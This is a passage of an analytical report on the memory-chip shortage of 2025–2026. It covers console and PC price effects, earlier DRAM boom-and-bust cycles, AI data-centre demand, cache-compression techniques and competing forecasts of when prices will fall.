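Console prices have risen when they would normally be falling. Microsoft raised American Xbox prices in May and October 2025, taking the Series X from $499 to $649. Memory was not the main cause, since most of the increase in memory contract prices came later and American tariffs were already raising the cost of imported electronics. In April 2026 Sony raised the standard PlayStation 5 from $550 to $650 and the PlayStation 5 Pro from $750 to $900. It cited pressure in the global economy and did not mention memory,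 although memory had become a significant cost by then.

The next table shows what each console's working memory would cost at DRAM's old and recent average prices. Consoles use graphics or low-power memory, whose prices differ from the average, so the results are only a guide. The last two rows use unconfirmed leaks from 2025.

| Console | Memory | At $0.25 a gigabit | At $1.90 a gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
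| Nintendo Switch 2 | 12 gigabytes | $24 | $182 |
| PlayStation 5, Xbox Series X | 16 gigabytes | $32 | $243 |
| Valve Steam Machine | 24 gigabytes | $48 | $365 |
| Next PlayStation (leak) | 30 gigabytes | $60 | $456 |
| Next Xbox (leak) | up to 48 gigabytes | $96 | $730 |

At the recent price, 48 gigabytes of memory would cost more than an Xbox Series X does in a shop. If the leaks were accurate, both companies have a strong reason to use less memory, delay their consoles, or charge far more than consoles have usually cost.

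Sony has said little about its next console. Mark Cerny, who led the design of the PlayStation 5, said in October 2025 that he hoped to use technology Sony was developing with the chip designer AMD in a console "in a few years' time". In February 2026 Sony's finance chief, Lin Tao, said the company had secured the minimum memory it needed for the current console to get through that year's holiday season. Later that month Bloomberg, citing people familiar with Sony's thinking, reported that the company was considering delaying the next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029.

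Microsoft's plans are more definite. In February 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said work on the chip for the next Xbox was on course to support a launch in 2027. In March, Microsoft gave the console's code name, Project Helix, and said it would also play PC games. It planned to send early versions to game developers in 2027. A launch that year therefore looks difficult, since studios usually need more than a few months with new hardware. The announcement did not include a price or memory size.

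Micron expects memory supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, which would affect a console launched in late 2027. Delaying the launch until 2029 might make the memory cheaper, but Sony and Microsoft can't count on that because Micron hasn't said when supply will meet demand.

Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said in February 2026 that memory prices had not had a large effect on that year's profit but could if they stayed high. Valve, the American company behind the Steam game store, had announced the Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, in November 2025 and had intended to give a price and release date by early 2026. In February it said that the shortage of memory and storage had forced it to reconsider both. The contract price of 16 gigabytes of ordinary DDR5, the amount in the Steam Machine excluding its graphics memory, rose from about $70 in October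 2025 to $384 in September 2026.

### What company buyers can do

Neil Shah, vice president of research at Counterpoint, told Swain that companies would have to decide carefully which equipment to upgrade and which to keep for longer. IDC advises anyone already planning to buy a phone or laptop to do so now, according to Gangwar. Device makers are among IDC's customers and would welcome that advice, but IDC's price forecasts support it. They imply that a $1,000 PC would cost about $1,160 in 2027 and only a few percent less than that by the end of 2028, so a company that waits two years would still pay more than it would today.

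Keeping an old machine therefore saves money only if the company can avoid replacing it until well after 2028. If a computer is likely to fail or become unusable before then, it is better to replace it early, while shops and distributors still have older stock. In October IDC thought that sellers worried about unsold PCs might offer promotions, though not a return to the prices of a year before.

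Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but businesses can buy security updates for up to three more years, at $61 per computer for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. The total of $427 is well below the price of most new PCs, so paying for updates may be cheaper than replacing a computer that otherwise works well. However, the updates end in October 2028, soon after IDC expects memory supply to start improving, and the company would then have to buy a new PC before prices had fallen far.

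Companies can also save on memory by buying laptops with 16 gigabytes and a free memory slot, then adding more when prices fall. Many thin laptops have memory that can't be replaced. Compatible modules from retired computers are worth keeping, because at September's contract price the chips on a 16-gigabyte module cost more than some complete laptops did before the shortage.

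## What could end the shortage sooner

Each of the last two memory booms ended in a price collapse that Micron's managers didn't recognize until it was close. This one could end the same way if AI companies spend less or can't get enough electricity, if some of today's orders prove unnecessary, or if buyers manage with less memory. By late November 2026, some buyers had begun to cut their orders, and forecasters expected NAND prices to start falling in 2027 and DRAM prices in 2028.

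### How the last two booms ended

In 2017 and 2018, phone makers and cloud companies competed for DRAM. The cloud companies bought more than they were installing, and in late 2018 they cut their orders while they used up the surplus. By then, memory makers were running the production lines they had equipped during the boom. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had held at $8.19 through the summer of 2018, but fell by nearly two-thirds to $2.94 by July 2019.

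The pandemic started the next boom. People working from home bought PCs, and device makers ordered extra chips in case deliveries failed. PC and phone sales dropped in 2022, when the device makers' warehouses were full and chipmakers were still raising output. The price of the same chip fell from $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.36 in June 2023.

The table gives Micron's adjusted gross margins from its quarterly results.

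| Boom | Highest margin | Lowest margin afterwards | Fall in quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 61%, quarter to August 2018 | 27%, quarter to November 2019 | 43% |
| 2021–2022 | 48%, quarter to early September 2021 | −31%, quarter to early March 2023 | 57% |
| Present | 87% so far, quarter to early September 2026 | – | – |

The −31% includes a $1.43 billion write-down of unsold chips. Without it, the margin would have been about 7%.

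Micron was confident near both peaks. In May 2018 it announced a plan to buy back $10 billion of its shares. That September it expected demand for DRAM, measured in bits, to grow about 20% in 2019. Three months later it lowered the estimate to about 16% and cut its investment plans. In March 2022 Mehrotra said Micron was on track for record revenue that fiscal year and well placed for 2023. Micron did set the record, but in June it forecast quarterly sales about a fifth below what analysts expected, and its revenue halved in fiscal 2023.

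Micron now knows more about customers' plans from its contracts, but its forecast for 2028 extends much further ahead than it managed to foresee in 2018 or 2022.

### A cut in AI spending

The larger the shortage, the further AI spending would have to fall to end it, and banks disagree about its size. JPMorgan puts the shortfall for 2027 at 19%. Goldman Sachs puts the DRAM shortfall at 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. The banks are probably measuring different things. JPMorgan may be counting chips that buyers would want at lower prices, while Goldman may be counting only the demand that remains after high prices have driven some buyers away.

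If data centres account for half of DRAM demand, they would have to cut their planned purchases by 38% to close JPMorgan's gap, or by about 10% to close Goldman's.

Falling demand for AI chips would also increase the supply of other memory. If a quarter of the industry's DRAM wafers went to HBM and AI companies cut their HBM orders by a fifth, makers could move 5 of every 100 wafers back to conventional DRAM. Conventional DRAM would then get 80 wafers instead of 75, raising its supply by nearly 7% while demand for servers was weakening.

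Investors had several reasons to worry about AI spending that autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months are weak evidence of a slowdown, but OpenAI's suppliers are building data centres on the assumption that it will grow very fast. *미국發 반도체 쇼크⋯삼성전자·SK하이닉스 3%대 급락* (윤, 2026) reports that neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, were finding it harder to raise money, and that Nvidia said it would be more selective about helping them. Micron's shares fell 13.9% on 20 November.

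Kim Yong-kwan, a president in Samsung's chip division, replied that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market. If that is also their share of memory demand, halving their purchases would cut total demand by about 4%. That would only slightly narrow JPMorgan's estimated gap but close most of Goldman's.

Memory prices could themselves force a cut. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that large cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If those companies spent $100 in 2025, these percentages give the following amounts:

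| Year | Total spending | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $198 | $93 | $105 |
| 2027 | $297 | $202 | $95 |

Spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by about 9% while spending on memory more than doubled. Cloud companies would more likely raise their budgets further or buy less memory, because the memory is useless without the rest.

### What happened when Chinese buyers cut their orders

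In the last quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies reduced their planned memory purchases for 2027. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) attributes the cuts to trouble getting AI processors, high inventories and slow progress in making money from AI.

North American cloud companies quickly bought the server DRAM that the Chinese companies had given up. They also ordered more SSDs, but not enough to replace the cancelled orders, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). DRAM makers evidently still had customers waiting, while NAND makers had too few.

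TrendForce now expects NAND to be in oversupply in 2027. Mehrotra's warning covered storage as well as memory, so if TrendForce is right, the storage part of his warning will start to prove wrong within months. Micron earns much less revenue from NAND than from DRAM, but NAND prices were rising faster when he spoke.

The DRAM result offers Micron only limited reassurance. The Chinese companies cut purchases that their long-term contracts did not cover, and the North American companies had money to spend. If the largest American buyers cut their purchases instead, no group of similar size could replace them.

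### Power and grid connections

A data centre can't use memory until it has electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had AI chips in inventory because it lacked powered buildings for them. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

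A gigawatt of power can run about 5,000 Vera Rubin racks at 200 kilowatts each, and those racks hold about 0.375 exabytes of DRAM, or 0.7% of a year's DRAM output at the current rate. If delays pushed 10 gigawatts of planned racks from 2027 into 2028, about 7% of a year's output would be available to other buyers in 2027. The delays would then make supply tighter in 2028, unless the projects were cancelled.

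Companies often find ways to get around slow grid connections. Musk's xAI used gas turbines to power its Memphis site while it waited for a full connection. Operators also tend to buy memory before a building is ready, for fear of not getting any later, so a construction delay may take months to affect orders. But memory that sits unused ties up money. On 21 November, Musk warned that delays in starting up data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital.

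Goldman lists data-centre delays among the main risks to its forecast for Samsung and SK Hynix, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). TrendForce told clients that the results of the US midterm elections could affect how fast companies build data centres.

### Orders that buyers may not need

Besides placing the same order with two suppliers, nervous buyers build up stock, which has a surprisingly large effect on sales. Suppose buyers use one unit of memory a week and normally keep four weeks' supply. One year they increase that to eight weeks' supply, and the next year they go back to four.

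| Year | Memory used | Change in stock | Memory bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Building up stock | 52 | +4 | 56 |
| Running it down | 52 | −4 | 48 |

Purchases fall 14% from the second year to the third, although buyers use the same amount of memory throughout. Small changes in demand move memory prices a lot, so that drop could be enough to cause a slump.

Take-or-pay contracts discourage this kind of ordering, but most sales still aren't covered by contracts as strict as Micron's. SK Hynix said in October that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM output through 2029, including deals still under negotiation. It had secured at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. If a customer is negotiating with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the same chips, all three companies could count those chips in their estimates of demand.

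Nobody outside these companies knows how much double counting there is. The Chinese cloud companies' high inventories show that some buyers had ordered ahead of their needs. But North American buyers took the DRAM those companies gave up, which suggests that most of the demand did not come from fear, unless the new buyers were also stockpiling.

The consumer market is closer to the end of the shortage. Buyers of consumer DRAM on the spot market prefer using up their stocks to buying more, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

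### Servers and phones with less memory

Some cloud companies have already switched to smaller memory modules in their servers. If a fifth of new servers had half as much memory as planned, demand for server memory would fall 10% below plan. The effect seems smaller so far, because Micron says memory per server is still increasing, though more slowly than it had expected.

PC and phone makers are doing the same with storage. TrendForce expects them to fit less NAND in each device to limit price rises (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*).

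These savings reduce the shortage now but would partly reverse if memory got cheaper. A company that chose 64-gigabyte modules because of the price may later fill its empty slots. That would slow a fall in prices but probably not prevent one, because a buyer in a slump may have no money for upgrades.

### Compressing the cache

Software can shrink the key-value cache by storing each number at lower precision or deleting entries the model is unlikely to use. The table shows savings measured in three papers from 2025: Zandieh and colleagues' *TurboQuant*, Kim and colleagues' *KVzip*, and Cai and colleagues' *R-KV*.

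| Method | How it saves memory | Reduction in cache size | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant, standard setting | 3.5 bits per number instead of 16 | 4.6-fold | No measurable loss |
| TurboQuant, stronger setting | 2.5 bits per number | 6.4-fold | Slight loss |
| KVzip | Deletes less useful entries | 3- to 4-fold | Negligible loss |
| R-KV | Deletes repetitive reasoning steps | 10-fold | Almost none on maths problems |

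TurboQuant is the Google technique that worried DRAM hoarders in spring 2026. Applied to the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, its standard setting would shrink a full-length cache from 42.9 gigabytes to 9.3. One Vera Rubin rack could then keep about 2,200 of these caches in HBM instead of 480.

If caches filled a third of data-centre DRAM and every operator shrank them to a quarter of their size, data centres would need 25% less DRAM, and the world about 12% less. The global saving would be more than twice the shortfall Goldman forecasts for 2027.

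The real saving will almost certainly be smaller. The papers compare their methods with an uncompressed 16-bit cache, but many operators already store caches at 8 bits or use models designed to need smaller ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in 2024 whose cache was 93% smaller than its predecessor's, and demand for memory has soared since.

Operators can also use the memory they save to run more AI. In *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025), Łańcucki and colleagues shrank the cache eightfold and used the freed memory to let the models reason for longer. The models scored higher on maths, science and programming tests with the same amount of computing. An AI company competing on quality would probably make the same choice, at least while it had money to buy memory. Compression threatens memory prices more if budgets stop growing, because operators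 could then cancel orders for memory they no longer needed.

### Supply that arrives faster than Micron expects

Morgan Stanley warned in November that new factories would start production from late 2027 and reduce memory makers' profitability from 2028. This is consistent with the later dates for most of Micron's own DRAM projects, because the Korean makers are ahead with some of theirs.

Goldman expects the output of CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker, measured in bits, to grow 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. But if CXMT makes 10% of the world's bits in 2026 and other makers grow 24% a year, its faster growth adds less than 2% to total supply in 2028. Goldman expects the shortfall to shrink by about four percentage points between 2027 and 2028, so much of the reduction must come from weaker demand for PCs and phones, which Goldman also cites.

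NAND supply is growing faster. TrendForce expects 25–30% more bits in 2027, while Micron forecasts growth in the low-to-mid 20s percent. Makers are adding production lines and switching to flash with more layers and more bits per cell. YMTC, the Chinese NAND maker, has also become more flexible in price negotiations, and discounts from a growing supplier put pressure on the others to follow.

### Prices since the September call

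On 30 September, the day of Micron's call, TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND. By late November it had cut the NAND forecast to 8–13%. The next table shows its forecasts as of November, including those for DRAM reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND |
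|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | up 10–15% | up 8–13% |
| January–March 2027 | up 5–10% | down 0–5% |
| April–June 2027 | up 3–8% | down for all products |
| July–September 2027 | up 0–5% | – |
| October–December 2027 | up 0–5% | – |

At the midpoints of the ranges TrendForce gave on 18 November, DRAM would cost about 19% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. On 27 November, TrendForce said prices might not rise at all in the second half of 2027.

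Fears about data-centre investment after the US midterm elections pushed DRAM spot prices down for two consecutive days in early November, according to *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* (이, 2026). On 27 November, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averaged $60.33 and an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip $42.71, both down by less than 1% from the previous trading day. NAND prices fell faster, with a 512-gigabit chip averaging $13.79 on 23 November, down 3.2% from the previous count.

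The DDR4 chip's spot price was still 19% higher than in June and 55% higher than its October contract price. If the DDR5 chip's contract price rose as TrendForce forecast, from $48 in September to about $54, its spot price was roughly 12% above the contract price. Spot prices were still above contract prices, so DRAM remained scarce at the end of November.

### Why slower rises don't mean looser supply

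Prices rise while a shortage is getting worse, or while contract prices are still adjusting to it. They can stop rising once they are high enough that the least committed buyers drop out, even though the shortage remains. In the earlier invented market, the price settled just above $20, but buyers would still have wanted ten more chips at the old price.

Makers may also be shipping less to some customers while prices level off. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading DRAM makers would shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This probably refers to the chips left for smaller buyers after the makers have served their large customers, since the makers' total output is growing.

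Slower increases in contract prices can still come before a collapse. In 2018 the DDR4 contract price was flat for months before it fell steeply, but the spot price had already dropped below it. The gap between the two prices is therefore a more useful warning than the pace of contract increases, and in November 2026 it still indicated a DRAM shortage.

Prices can fall even while supply is short by historical standards. JPMorgan expects the shortfall to narrow from 19% to 15% between 2027 and 2028. With the elasticity of 0.15 used earlier, that would lower prices by about 27%, to about three times their level in a balanced market.

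### What the forecasters expect

Memory makers expect the shortage to last longer than most outside forecasters do. Samsung said in October that it would last through 2028 because new factories and equipment take time. Most of those forecasters expect prices to stop rising in 2027 and fall in 2028. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the makers' claims, but "years earlier" is too strong for DRAM. In its main scenario, TrendForce expects prices to fall from the first quarter of 2028, about a year before Samsung's forecast ends.

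The table compares the forecasts. The forecast by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, comes from TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. The forecast by BNP Paribas, a French bank, comes from *삼성전자·SK하이닉스 6%↓⋯하루 만에 반락* (성, 2026).

| Forecaster | Expectation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Shortage through 2028 | Sells memory |
| SK Hynix | Output effectively sold through 2029 | Sells memory |
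| TrendForce | DRAM prices fall from early 2028, or late 2027 if server demand weakens | Sells research |
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stabilize around mid-2027 | Sells research |
| IDC | Supply starts to improve in 2028 | Sells research, including to device makers |
| Goldman Sachs | Near balance in 2028; conventional DRAM prices fall about 19% | Bank; recommends buying Samsung and SK Hynix shares |
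| BNP Paribas | Oversupply could cut memory prices 20% in 2028 | Bank; no longer recommends buying Micron shares |
| GF Securities | DRAM price halves in 2028, from $16 to $8 a gigabyte | Broker |

Even most sceptics don't predict cheap memory. Goldman expects conventional DRAM to average 32% more in 2027 than in 2026. Most of that increase has already happened. If prices stayed at their late-2026 level, the 2027 average would be about 27% higher than that of 2026. After a 19% fall, the 2028 average would be about 7% above that of 2026. GF's $8 a gigabyte, or $1 a gigabit, is four times the old price of 25 cents and about the same as the 2018 peak for server modules.

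Jim Handy, the memory analyst who defended the makers' pricing, is gloomier about their future. He told Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, that prices could eventually return to their 2024 levels if the largest cloud companies cut AI spending, a fall of roughly 80% from the recent average. The DDR4 chip lost about two-thirds of its value in each of the last two slumps, though it fell from much lower peaks.

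None of these forecasters has been accurate enough to settle the argument. TrendForce tends to lag the market. At the start of 2026 it expected DRAM contract prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter, but *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised that forecast to 90–95%. TrendForce's forecasts were too low as prices climbed, and by the autumn they were too high for NAND. As late as 30 July it expected tight supply to keep DRAM prices rising through 2027. If it is lagging again, prices could start falling sooner than it now predicts.

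IDC underestimated how badly the shortage would hurt PC sales. Samsung stopped work on a new plant in early 2024, which suggests it did not foresee this boom. Swain noted that industry forecasts before September 2026 had supply and demand returning to balance in 2028. Goldman has now returned to roughly that date.

Morgan Stanley's record shows how hard it is to time a downturn. Its analyst Shawn Kim warned of a memory "winter" in August 2021, at least a year and a half before the worst of the slump. In September 2024 he gave a similar warning and cut his target price for SK Hynix shares to 120,000 won. Conventional DRAM prices did fall that autumn, but the AI boom then more than offset the decline. On 23 November 2026, after three months of heavy losses, SK Hynix shares closed at 1,085,000 won.
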